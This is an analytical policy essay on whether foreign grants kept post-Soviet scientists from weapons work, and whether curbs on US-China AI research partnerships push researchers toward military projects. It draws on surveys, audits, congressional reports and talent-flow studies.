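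A Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008), a later article based on the same survey, describes the sampling. The ISTC supplied lists of scientists at each institute who had received its money and of those whose applications had failed. Ball and Gerber sampled at random from both lists, and the interviewers added scientists who had never applied. Only 7.4% of the scientists contacted refused to take part.

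The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a December 2004 lecture in which Ball presented the main results. About 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing than their colleagues.

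These percentages are not quite consistent. According to the summary, half of the scientists had received Western grants, which would make the average 18.5%. But the survey deliberately oversampled ISTC grant holders. After Gerber and Ball correct for this, about 40% of scientists had a foreign grant, and the average is about 20%. The published article gives one-fifth, which is probably the figure to use.

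The difference between 12% and 25% is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

### Whether the grants made the difference

The ISTC chose projects partly on scientific merit, and the Russian government had to approve each one. Scientists who received grants may therefore already have been more capable, better connected or more trusted than those who did not, and scientists with good prospects at home have less reason to consider working for North Korea.

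Even if grants changed nobody's mind, Ball and Gerber could have found that 12% of grant holders and 25% of other scientists would consider moving, because scientists with good prospects may have been more likely to hold grants. Two invented examples show how strong that selection would need to be. In the first, 10% of scientists with good prospects and 30% of those with poor prospects would consider moving. The selection would then have to be extremely lopsided, with 90% of grant holders and only 25% of the others having good prospects. In the second, the rates are 0% and 50%, and it would be enough for 76% of grant holders and 50% of the others to have good prospects, which is easy to believe. The survey doesn't show which example is closer to the truth.

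Many of the scientists had also won Russian grants, which let Ball and Gerber check whether grants simply went to the best scientists, who were also the least willing to leave. If so, scientists with Russian grants should also have been less willing to leave, but those grants made no difference.

This is the best evidence that something specific to Western support mattered, but it has two weaknesses. More than three-quarters of the scientists had received a Russian grant in the previous ten years, so having one did little to distinguish a scientist from the others. Russian grants also tended to be small, and a large one might have worked as well as a Western grant. In that case, the scientists needed income rather than foreign colleagues.

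Patriotism may have biased the comparison in the opposite direction. Scientists who had never applied for a foreign grant felt a stronger duty to serve Russia, by about half a standard deviation on Gerber and Ball's scale. If that duty makes people less willing to work for a foreign government, it should have made the scientists without Western grants more reluctant. They were still more willing than the scientists with grants, so the grants may have reduced willingness by more than the raw gap between the two groups.

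Telling an interviewer that one might work in Iran is also very different from moving there, and a biologist who said so may have had a hospital job in mind. Dishonest answers are a greater problem. The interviewers promised confidentiality, but they also explained that they were evaluating Western programmes for Russian science, so a scientist who hoped for another Western grant had an obvious reason not to express an interest in North Korea. Scientists without grants had less to lose, and that alone could account for some of the difference between the two groups.

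The survey also left out scientists who had already left. The interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists they first selected because they were working abroad or in other distant places. Most were probably in Western countries, but the interviewers had no way to ask them.

### Moving to Iran and building missiles at home

The larger problem with applying this research to today's restrictions is that Ball and Gerber studied a different danger. Western governments in the 1990s worried that Russian scientists would sell their knowledge abroad, whereas critics of today's restrictions worry that scientists will work on weapons for their own government. A scientist may feel very differently about these two choices.

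In the survey, 71% of the scientists agreed that they had an obligation to serve Russia's national interests, and 62% agreed that Russians who did military work abroad were hurting Russia. As Gerber and Ball point out, this sense of duty gave Soviet scientists a motive for weapons research during the Cold War. It could also stop them from helping a foreign government that might one day threaten Russia. A physicist with this sense of duty might refuse to go to Iran but gladly accept a job at a Russian missile institute.

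One result does concern military work inside Russia. About 61% of respondents agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists "to do more work that has non-military applications". The statement was about Russian scientists in general, so respondents did not have to report their own work. All twenty institutes had received ISTC money, which gave their staff a reason to speak well of it. More civilian work also did not necessarily mean less military work, since many laboratories had little work of any kind and could do both.

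The survey offers some evidence on whether foreign contact changes what scientists think is right. Two-thirds agreed that a scientist bears moral responsibility for how his employers use his work. But scientists who had led a project with a foreign grant scored lower on a scale of moral responsibility than those who had never applied for one. Scientists who had attended more foreign conferences scored slightly higher than those who had attended fewer. Gerber and Ball call these results inconsistent and hard to interpret. The results give little support to the idea that Western partners taught Russians to feel more responsible for what others did with their research.

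In earlier discussion groups with Russian physicists who had received ISTC money, one group compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever the client pays for. If many physicists felt that way, the ISTC was right to concentrate on paying them.

The scientists who mattered most were also the hardest to survey. Russia's nuclear ministry would not let Ball and Gerber into its institutes, so the twenty institutes they surveyed were all "open" ones, which did some military research but did not belong to the weapons industry. In 2004 they surveyed 600 more people at eleven closed biological institutes, on condition that the institutes' own employees did the interviewing. Respondents were unlikely to tell a co-worker that they were thinking of moving to Syria. Gerber and Ball left these interviews out of their 2008 article, although answers on the article's topics were similar to those from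 the open institutes.

Willingness to emigrate is too narrow a measure even of how weapons knowledge spreads abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) wrote that the problem was increasingly the training of foreigners in Russia. In July 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that scientists could also pass on information while travelling or over the internet, and that one or two spies could do great damage.

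A weapons programme might need only one well-chosen expert. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute. Reports linked him to Iran's nuclear programme, but he denied helping it and said that his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Whether or not he helped Iran, a survey of 602 people is a poor way to identify a single scientist who will go to work for another country's weapons programme.

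### What $500 did

A better-designed study of foreign grants examines those from the financier George Soros, who announced in December 1992 that he would give $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation began with emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time. To hand out the money quickly, it set a simple requirement of at least three papers published since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals. Scientists also had to show that they were poor and promise to spend most of 1993 on their research.

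*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011), an early version of the study, used this rule to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the scientists' quality. A scientist with three papers got the grant and one with two did not, though they were probably about equally able. If their careers then diverged sharply, the $500 was the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity because it looks for a jump in results at the cutoff. It answers the main objection to Ball and Gerber's comparison, at least for scientists near the cutoff.

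*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) studies a grant programme that reached more than 28,000 scientists. It finds that the grants more than doubled the number of papers published by scientists near the cutoff, though the total remained small because they had been publishing less than one paper a year. The grants also made these scientists more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted for years.

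In the early version, Ganguli found that the grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where other funding was scarcer. They seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A second grant, of $1,000 for the best scientists' research teams, seems to have made emigration more likely, probably because scientists who kept publishing could still find jobs abroad.

Ganguli's results strongly support one part of the argument about income, that scientists who have almost nothing will do different work for a modest amount of foreign money. But she did not measure military work. She tracked scientists through their papers, so someone who stopped publishing to join a secret missile project would probably look much like someone who stopped to open a shop.

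Most researchers who left Russian science in the 1990s probably did not go to weapons projects. The number of researchers fell by about half, and the state could not pay for many new weapons. Thousands emigrated, and others found better-paid work in Russia. Without a grant, a physicist who stayed in the laboratory because of one would therefore usually have left for a private company or a Western university rather than a weapons project.

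Ganguli also explains that the grants had a large effect because the scientists had few other sources of money. Studies in richer countries usually find that a single grant has little effect, because scientists who miss out can find other funding. Losing a foreign grant should likewise do less harm where the home government funds civilian research well.

### What the auditors found

The US Energy Department had its own scheme for Soviet weapons scientists, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP). It paid them to develop civilian products with American companies, and sent some of the money through the ISTC's payment system. The harshest assessment of IPP is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

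The auditors obtained payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants and found that 54% of the participants had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They also found that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. In July 2007 the auditors visited a Russian institute that an American official believed had worked on biological weapons. The leader of a project there told them that neither he nor the institute had ever done so, and the Energy Department cancelled the project later that month.

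Paying civilian scientists was a failure by the programme's own standard, because Congress had meant the money for people who knew how to make weapons. The payments are less clearly a failure if the aim is to keep young researchers from taking up military work. But officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and retain young scientists and keep their facilities running. At an institute that also does weapons research, this could help military work as much as civilian work.

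The Energy Department claimed to have created 2,790 long-term private jobs for weapons scientists, but the auditors could not verify many of them. Of 510 jobs reported from a nuclear fuel project, no more than 12 were left. Nearly a third of the 2,790 were part-time, so some scientists may have continued weapons-related research for the rest of the week.

Officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that the auditors visited said that they now paid salaries regularly, that funding had increased, and that there was little danger of their scientists moving to countries of concern. Many worried more about losing people to the United States and Western Europe. The officials would have been embarrassed to say that their scientists might go to Iran, but they also had a reason to exaggerate that danger, because it justified the American money. Their answers therefore deserve some weight.

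The officials' statements don't contradict Ball and Gerber. The Russian economy grew by about 6% a year between 1998 and 2006, and many of the same officials said that the IPP had helped a great deal in the late 1990s. A fifth of scientists could also have been willing to consider a move in 2002 without any of them actually moving. Together, the two sources suggest that Russian state money eventually did much of what the Western grants had been doing. That fits the idea that income did more than foreign contact to keep scientists in Russia.

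In early 2008 two members of Congress, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, accused the Energy Department of subsidising two Russian institutes that were helping to build Iran's first nuclear power reactor, at Bushehr (Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran* (2008)). One of the institutes, in Nizhny Novgorod, had received $2.65 million for geological mapping and had also worked on automated controls for the reactor, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group.

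The Russian government had openly agreed to build the reactor, a civilian power plant, but the State Department had argued that it gave Iran cover for acquiring weapons technology. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman denied that the American programme was helping Iran and said that it paid scientists only when they delivered a product. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that when Dingell asked whether some of the money had gone to the institutes' overheads, Bodman said he didn't know.

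Nobody showed that American money had paid for work on Bushehr. But a foreign grant for maps can let an institute spend more of its own money on reactor controls, even if different people do the two jobs. The scientists did the Bushehr work in Nizhny Novgorod and didn't have to emigrate, so Ball and Gerber's question about moving to Iran would not have detected it.

Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC could have provided a more direct test of what happens when foreign support ends. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* described how Russia signalled for more than a year that it would leave, and linked the decision to Russian scientists' declining political influence. Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. Many of the centre's former grant holders were still working, and the Russian state could by then afford to hire them for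 defence research. Comparing them with colleagues who had never had a Western grant could have shown whether they took up more military work after 2015, before the war in Ukraine changed Russian science again, but nobody seems to have done this.

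## Whether AI researchers who lose foreign partners turn to military work

In 1993 a $500 grant could keep a Russian physicist in research because almost nobody else would pay him. By contrast, companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Google and OpenAI compete to hire AI researchers in China and the United States, and a professor who loses a foreign co-author usually keeps her salary. The Soviet evidence best supports the argument that scientists turn to military work because they need the income, so that argument is weak for these AI researchers.

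Researchers can also take up military work for reasons other than poverty. Their civilian careers may stall without foreign co-authors, or they may come to depend on the state for equipment and permission to travel. In China they may not have to change jobs, which makes the move easier and harder for outsiders to notice.

### What counts as a military project

The American armed forces have paid for open AI research since the field began. A professor can improve image recognition with money from the Office of Naval Research, publish all her results and never work on a weapon. Classified work normally requires a security clearance, which generally only citizens can get. Most of it takes place at arms companies and government laboratories, so an American academic who wants to design targeting systems usually has to leave her university.

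Chinese AI researchers who lose foreign partners can often take on military work without leaving their universities. ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker* classifies Peking University as civilian but records that it has "secret" security credentials, which qualify an institution to take on classified projects. The Harbin Institute of Technology has "top secret" credentials. A researcher there could work on both a language model and an army contract, with the same students and computers.

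American and Chinese companies differ less in their military ties. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so people who had joined those companies to build chatbots now worked for a military supplier. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the Chinese military had looked for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for a command system. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a syndicated news summary, the committees also found that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of the AI company Zhipu. The summary does not give the subject of those meetings.

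It seems best to count researchers as doing military work only if they knowingly work on something that armed forces commissioned or paid for. By this definition, an engineer at DeepSeek is not doing military work just because an army downloads and uses an open-weight model he helped build. The professor with the Navy grant is doing military work, although calling her a weapons researcher would be misleading.

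### Chinese universities with military contracts

In their study of contract notices, McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two AI contracts from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. Fifty-one of them were universities, including these:

| University | AI contracts, 2023–24 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | 33 | Defence |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | 15 | Civilian |
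| Harbin Engineering | 10 | Defence |
| Tsinghua | 7 | Civilian |
| Beijing Jiaotong | 7 | Civilian |
| East China Normal | 5 | Civilian |
| Nankai | 3 | Civilian |

The two defence universities belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities that work closely with the armed forces. All seven, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, won AI contracts, so the professor's colleague may have been doing military work throughout their partnership. ASPI rates East China Normal and Nankai as low-risk partners.

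The contracts were for applied work. Tsinghua was to write software that generates false targets for drones, probably to test the drones' targeting systems. East China Normal, which began as a teacher-training university, was to model the surroundings of unmanned vehicles to help them navigate.

Where the notices listed a price, the average contract for a research institution was only about $161,000. At that rate, Shanghai Jiao Tong's 15 contracts would have brought in about $2.4 million over two years, a small fraction of the university's research income, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The true total is probably higher, because the notices leave out secret contracts, and McFaul and colleagues point out that a supplier that does well on a public contract may later get unadvertised ones.

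*Brain Scanning* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2025), an opinion piece by two American defence scholars, describes China's civilian and military research as seamlessly integrated. The contracts suggest that they are less integrated than that. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with long-standing defence ties, and the average contract for a state-owned company was worth more than four times as much as one for a private firm or a university. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the military's public requests are unusually specific, probably because it wants to attract commercial suppliers from outside the defence industry, and it would have less need to advertise if it could simply call on them.

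The notices don't show whether losing foreign partners led anyone to these contracts, because they name institutions rather than researchers and cover only two years. The available dates suggest that other causes came first. Seventy-three of the private suppliers were founded between 2015 and 2017, before the China Initiative began, when the government was already encouraging private firms to enter the arms business.

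Shanghai Jiao Tong University was doing military work before it lost its American partners, and that work was one of the reasons it lost them. It had won a military contract for research on neural networks by November 2023. In September 2024 the House Select Committee on China criticised its defence ties, and the University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan University to its research blacklist, according to *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026).

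### Who returns to China

Suspicion and visa trouble could also push Chinese AI researchers out of the United States and into military work at home, as happened to Qian Xuesen. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers who had earned undergraduate degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

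With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who went to China could be between about 5% and 17%. Even so, there was no mass return during these six years, which included the China Initiative, the pandemic and repeated visa restrictions. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed, so these AI researchers seem to have behaved much like their predecessors.

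Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot in 2023. More recently, KrASIA reports, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. None of these jobs is obviously military, though the professors might win army contracts. According to the House committees, the Chinese military has explored using Moonshot's Kimi models on closed networks, so Yang's work may have reached it without his joining any military project.

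Few scientists went home, but those who did were prominent. DiEuliis and Giordano argue that such people greatly strengthen China's dual-use research, though they give no data on what returning scientists work on.

### Who never leaves

More AI researchers now stay in China from the start. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2026, examined more than 10,000 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Of those with first degrees from China, 69% worked there, up from 57% in 2022. China employed 41% of all authors, up from 27% in 2022, while the United States' share fell from 46% to 34%.

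The study also found 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every researcher of American origin in China, compared with 46 in 2022. This ratio compares people already in place, some of whom may have moved decades ago, although news reports in October, such as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), treated it as a count of moves in each direction. Origin here means the country where a researcher earned a first degree, so a Chinese citizen who earned one at Michigan and then went home would count as an American in China. The fall from 46 to 30 could partly reflect an increase in such returns.

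The study's percentages also suggest that few of the researchers now in China came back from abroad. Authors with Chinese first degrees who worked outside China made up about 20% of all NeurIPS authors in 2022 (43% of a 46% share) and about 18% in 2025 (31% of 57%). The conference roughly doubled in size over that period, so the number working abroad must have grown considerably. China's share of the authors rose mainly because many more people did leading research without leaving China, or after only a short stay abroad.

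The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says AI researchers likely stay in China because of good jobs in the country's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, calls that industry "formidable" and names DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution, which found that China now produces researchers who work on leading models and have never trained, worked or published abroad.

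Visa rules may affect even researchers who have never had a foreign partner, by keeping them in a country where the armed forces can offer them work. Suppose 5% of AI researchers in China do some military work (an invented figure), and American visa rules keep 1,000 researchers there who would otherwise have gone to California. China's armed forces would then gain about 50 researchers, even if nobody had become more willing to work for them. This effect may well matter more than the one critics usually describe, in which researchers turn to military work because they have lost foreign partners.

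It may also grow. IANS notes that many researchers at NeurIPS 2025 had probably chosen where to study or work several years earlier, before the latest American visa restrictions and research cuts.

### American scientists who changed topic

Losing Chinese partners seems to change what American scientists work on. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used difference-in-differences to compare two groups of scientists in the United States who worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and had led or co-led at least one grant. One group had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and the other had collaborated only with people in other foreign countries. After matching the groups on field, career stage, funding and publications, the researchers had 6,926 scientists with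 Chinese partners and 13,685 without.

They measured topic change by the journals that a scientist cites. For each paper they counted the citations to every journal, and compared the counts with those from the scientist's papers in an earlier five-year period:

topic change = 1 − cos(new citations, old citations)

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of citations have the same proportions and 0 if they share no journals. Suppose a scientist used to cite only a robotics journal, and her new paper cites it six times and a medical journal eight times. The cosine is 6 / √(6² + 8²) = 0.6, so her topic change is 0.4.

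From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners changed topic more than the comparison group. Their annual federal funding was also 17.5% lower than it would have been if it had changed as the comparison group's did. On average, those who changed topic lost less funding than those who didn't, but in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors, they lost more.

The measure shows how much a scientist's research changed, but not in which direction, so a move from medical imaging to missile guidance could score the same as the reverse. Li and colleagues name only one scientist, Gang Chen, an MIT engineer against whom prosecutors dropped charges in 2022. He moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics, which looks like a move away from a sensitive subject, as one would expect from people who fear investigation.

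The funding results also give little evidence that many of these scientists moved into defence work. Federal funding includes Pentagon grants, so if many of them had replaced civilian money with military money, their total federal funding should have fallen less. The military share of the smaller total could still have risen, but the study would not show this because it puts the Pentagon in the same category as NSF.

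Some scientists might have moved to classified projects, and the study gives a rough upper limit on how many. By the end of 2021, 8% of those with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. That difference of three percentage points amounts to about 200 of 6,926 scientists. Most of them probably retired early, joined companies or left the country. Nearly two-thirds were of Asian descent, a group that includes many foreign citizens who could not get a clearance. The losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences, but the study has no separate figure for AI.

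### Whether Americans need defence money more

Universities might turn to the Pentagon if civilian funding ran short. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress rejected most of the cut. If Congress had agreed, many computer scientists would have had to look for other funders, whether or not they had partners in China.

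The restrictions on partners don't create the same need. NSF's policy makes the professor choose between her grant and joint work with her colleague on the funded research. If she gives up that work, she keeps her civilian money and has no financial reason to approach the Pentagon. If she refuses, the Pentagon is unlikely to fund the work instead. According to the compliance company Kharon, the Pentagon has been unable since the start of fiscal year 2026 to fund fundamental research involving any institution on its blacklist, which has grown to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

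An AI researcher who works with a foreign colleague might lose him if she takes a Pentagon grant. Once restrictions have ended their collaboration, she may have one less reason to refuse defence money, though the restrictions don't make her need it.

Defence money can also cause partnerships to end. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, and that institutions began cutting those ties to comply. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) had given a similar warning in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They argued that military demand for AI would lead governments to censor civilian research, monitor researchers and limit international collaboration,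 and they asked universities to state publicly how much military work they would accept.

To keep scientists from leaving for China, DiEuliis and Giordano propose protected routes for dual-use research inside Defense Department programmes. The plan would also relieve civilian universities of such research. If the government adopted it, it would do more to draw American researchers into military work than the loss of Chinese co-authors would.

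Unhappy academics can also move to companies. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the United States, 41 now work for companies, and many of them had moved there from universities since 2019. More than half of the 41 work for one of seven large technology companies, including Google and Nvidia. Some of these companies now have military contracts, but the researchers probably moved for the pay and computing power.

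### What researchers say about military work

Most AI researchers can refuse military work, so their attitudes to it matter more than those of Soviet physicists did. In a survey of US AI professionals that Georgetown's CSET published in 2020, most respondents were positive or neutral about working on Defense Department-funded projects, and they were more willing if the project had a humanitarian purpose. In 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues published a survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Large majorities opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to military logistics.

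These results are consistent because researchers object to particular uses, so a general question about "military work" is too vague to predict much. For example, a computer scientist who would never design a weapon might be happy to help the Navy schedule repairs.

Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate the full-scale war in Ukraine and the armed forces' first purchases of language models. Employers have become more willing to do military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its employees protested, but by 2025 it was among the companies with the $200 million agreements. Its staff may have changed their minds, or those who objected most may have left.

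The CSET survey covered only the United States. A survey in China would be harder to interpret, because researchers at state universities have an obvious reason to say they would work for the military. The behaviour of institutions is better evidence. McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organisations bidding for the Chinese military's AI contracts, so there was no general refusal to do military work. However, universities and companies decide whether to bid, and the researchers who do the work may have had little say.

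### How to test the claim directly

Jia, Aghion, Li and their colleagues did not measure military work in any of their comparisons. A new study could do so with modest effort, because scientists usually name their funders at the end of a paper, and China's defence research programmes have recognisable names.

The quickest test would reuse Aghion and colleagues' two groups of Chinese researchers, those who had worked heavily with Americans before 2018 and those who had worked heavily with Europeans. It would measure the share of the AI researchers' papers in each group that listed a military funder before and after 2018. If losing American partners pushes people into military work, that share should have risen more among those who had worked with Americans.

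The Pentagon's listing of Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan in July 2026 offers a cleaner starting point, because individual researchers there did not choose the date. Comparing these universities with unlisted ones would not be enough, since the Pentagon may have picked them because their military work was already growing. It would be better to compare colleagues within the same university, as in this invented example:

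| Share of AI papers naming a military funder | Before listing | After listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with American partners | 4% | 7% | +3 points |
| Authors with European partners | 4% | 5% | +1 point |

The estimated effect is two percentage points. If the same comparison at unlisted universities gave a difference of half a point, that would probably be due to something other than the listing, such as NSF's letter of the same month, and the estimate would fall to one and a half points. The study would need about three years of papers after the listing, because winning grants and publishing research take time.

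The study's main weakness is that authors may stop naming military funders once they know that American officials look for such funding. Those with American partners have the most to lose and might stop first, so the study could show a fall in military work when it had risen. Checking contract notices and looking for co-authors from military institutes would help, but would still miss secret projects. European universities may also drop partners that the Pentagon has listed, which would make the study's two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

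An American version would be easier, because Li and colleagues' data already identify who funded each grant. Researchers could separate the Pentagon's grants from the rest and check whether scientists with Chinese partners came to rely more on Pentagon money after 2018. Stopping the count in September 2025 would be safest, because after that date a scientist may have dropped a Chinese partner to qualify for a Pentagon grant, and yearly figures would not show which came first.

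## What cooperation gives to military research, and rules that try to limit it

Researchers who continue to work with foreign partners may also help a foreign army. The Harbin Institute of Technology wins AI contracts from the Chinese military, so anything a professor teaches a colleague there could be used in a weapon. If that happens often, ending joint work would slow China's military programmes, and Americans might reasonably accept knowing less about Chinese AI in return.

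### What a partner can pass on

In 2006 a laboratory at Duke University, working with Air Force money, built a prototype "invisibility cloak", a material that steers microwaves around an object. A Chinese doctoral student there, Ruopeng Liu, encouraged his colleagues to work with a laboratory in China, and the Duke faculty agreed. In 2009 he and his Chinese partners published an improved version. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report of September 2025, adds that Liu allegedly passed unpublished research to China as well. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of such materials for stealth, probably for a fighter jet. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party. The committee also calls itself the Select Committee on China.)

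A former FBI official told NBC News that visitors from the Chinese laboratory had photographed Duke's equipment and later built a copy of it. Prosecutors never charged Liu with a crime.

A milder example in AI involves the research laboratory that Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 four researchers there published deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and soon became standard in image recognition. Two of the four later joined Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, which gave it their expertise in addition to the publicly available paper. The Commerce Department put Megvii on the Entity List in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

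The Chinese government encourages this kind of transfer. *Fox in the Henhouse* cites official directives that urge Chinese scholars abroad to take part-time posts in China, sign cooperative research agreements and use foreign laboratories and funding to support Chinese technology.

Jeffrey Stoff (2025), who founded a research-security centre, told the Senate that China's gains from fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish, often involve no espionage or theft as American criminal law defines them. He called official talk of China stealing secrets from universities misleading. This strengthens the case for restrictions, because a funding rule can stop legal transfers that prosecutors can't.

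Defenders of the restrictions also have a good answer to the complaint about lost visibility, since American co-authors rarely heard about defence contracts anyway. The partnerships seem to help Chinese researchers, because those in Aghion and colleagues' study did less influential work after losing them. If some of those researchers also work for the army, the army presumably loses something too.

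A country may not lose much in AI by letting its universities work with foreign partners. Professors in the United States and China typically don't know how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot train their models, so a ban on university partnerships protects little of the knowledge behind the best language models. University groups probably have more worth protecting in fields such as computer vision and drone control, where a small team can still do leading work.

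### How the House committee counted joint papers

Scientific papers usually acknowledge their funders at the end. The committee searched for papers that acknowledged American government support and also involved Chinese institutions, then identified those whose Chinese institutions belonged to what it calls China's defence research and industrial base. It published the first results in *CCP on the Quad* (2024) and the third set, on the Energy Department, in *Containment Breach*, written jointly with the House intelligence committee.

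| Report | Who paid | Period | Papers with Chinese partners | Of these, defence-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | About ten years | 8,800 | Over 2,000 |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Pentagon | June 2023 to June 2025 | 1,400 | Over 700 |
| *Containment Breach* | Energy Department | June 2023 to June 2025 | 4,350 | 2,200 |

The total in the first row comes from ABC News' *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*. The defence-linked figure comes from *House Committee*, a summary by the compliance company Kharon.

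The Pentagon was paying for a large amount of joint work with institutions that it listed as threats, which its rules at the time did not forbid for fundamental research. The share of defence-linked papers rose from about a quarter in the first count to half in the second. American researchers could have moved towards military partners as the political pressure on them grew, but it seems more likely that the committee defined the Chinese defence base more broadly in the second count.

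A count of this kind treats all work with a defence-linked university alike. It includes a paper whether a Harbin engineer helped to model a missile or a Harbin statistician checked a table, and even if the American learned more than the Chinese partner did. The Energy Department said it would review the third report's findings to "better assess, understand, and validate" them, according to Klepper and Tang.

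The committee's best evidence about harm comes from individual cases. It obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership helped China to develop materials for advanced weapons and to "continuously narrow the technology gap with more advanced countries". Chinese institutions have reasons to exaggerate their usefulness to national defence, but this account at least comes from the side that received the knowledge.

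None of these totals includes a separate figure for AI. The summary of *Fox in the Henhouse* lists AI among sensitive fields, along with hypersonics, quantum sensing and semiconductors, but its two case studies are about hypersonic flight and nitrogen research that allegedly led to better explosives. Kharon's summary of the 2024 report also mentions AI as one of several technologies.

One AI case that the committee has pursued is that of Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. He received Pentagon grants for years before he went to Beijing in 2020 to found a state-backed AI institute. In January 2024 the committee's chairman and other lawmakers asked why his American funding had continued. Zhu took expertise with him, but it is unclear whether the Chinese military gained from it. A ban on joint papers would not have prevented his move.

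In October 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP released more than 700 pages of investigative records from NSF's inspector general, together with a rebuttal of its critics, *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The records concern scientists who hid Chinese posts, pay or membership of talent programmes. They support better enforcement of the disclosure rules, which already prohibited this, but are much weaker evidence for banning partnerships that scientists declare.

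The investigations have still changed policy. After a Pentagon memo of 9 December 2025, officials barred fundamental-research awards to companies on the department's list of Chinese military companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI*. The committee announced on 19 October 2026 that the Pentagon's audits of universities that autumn had led to the end of more than 80 collaborations, but it did not give their fields.

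### Restricting work that anyone can read

Chinese weapons engineers can read a professor's published papers whether or not she wrote them with someone at Harbin, so critics of the restrictions question what a ban on joint work protects. American policy has followed similar reasoning since 1985, when President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 said that fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and that the government should classify information where security required control.

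The committee answers in *From Ph.D. to PLA* that calling research "fundamental" means only that it is intended for publication, not that it is harmless. It adds that China's system of military-civil fusion turns even basic findings into weapons.

The first point is right, but the second supports the critics. If the Chinese military builds weapons from published findings, it can continue to do so after Americans stop collaborating. A ban can protect only what joint work adds to the published paper, such as the layout of Duke's laboratory or the professor's advice on which training methods waste time. The sapphire measurements that nobody could repeat without visiting Moscow suggest such know-how can matter a great deal.

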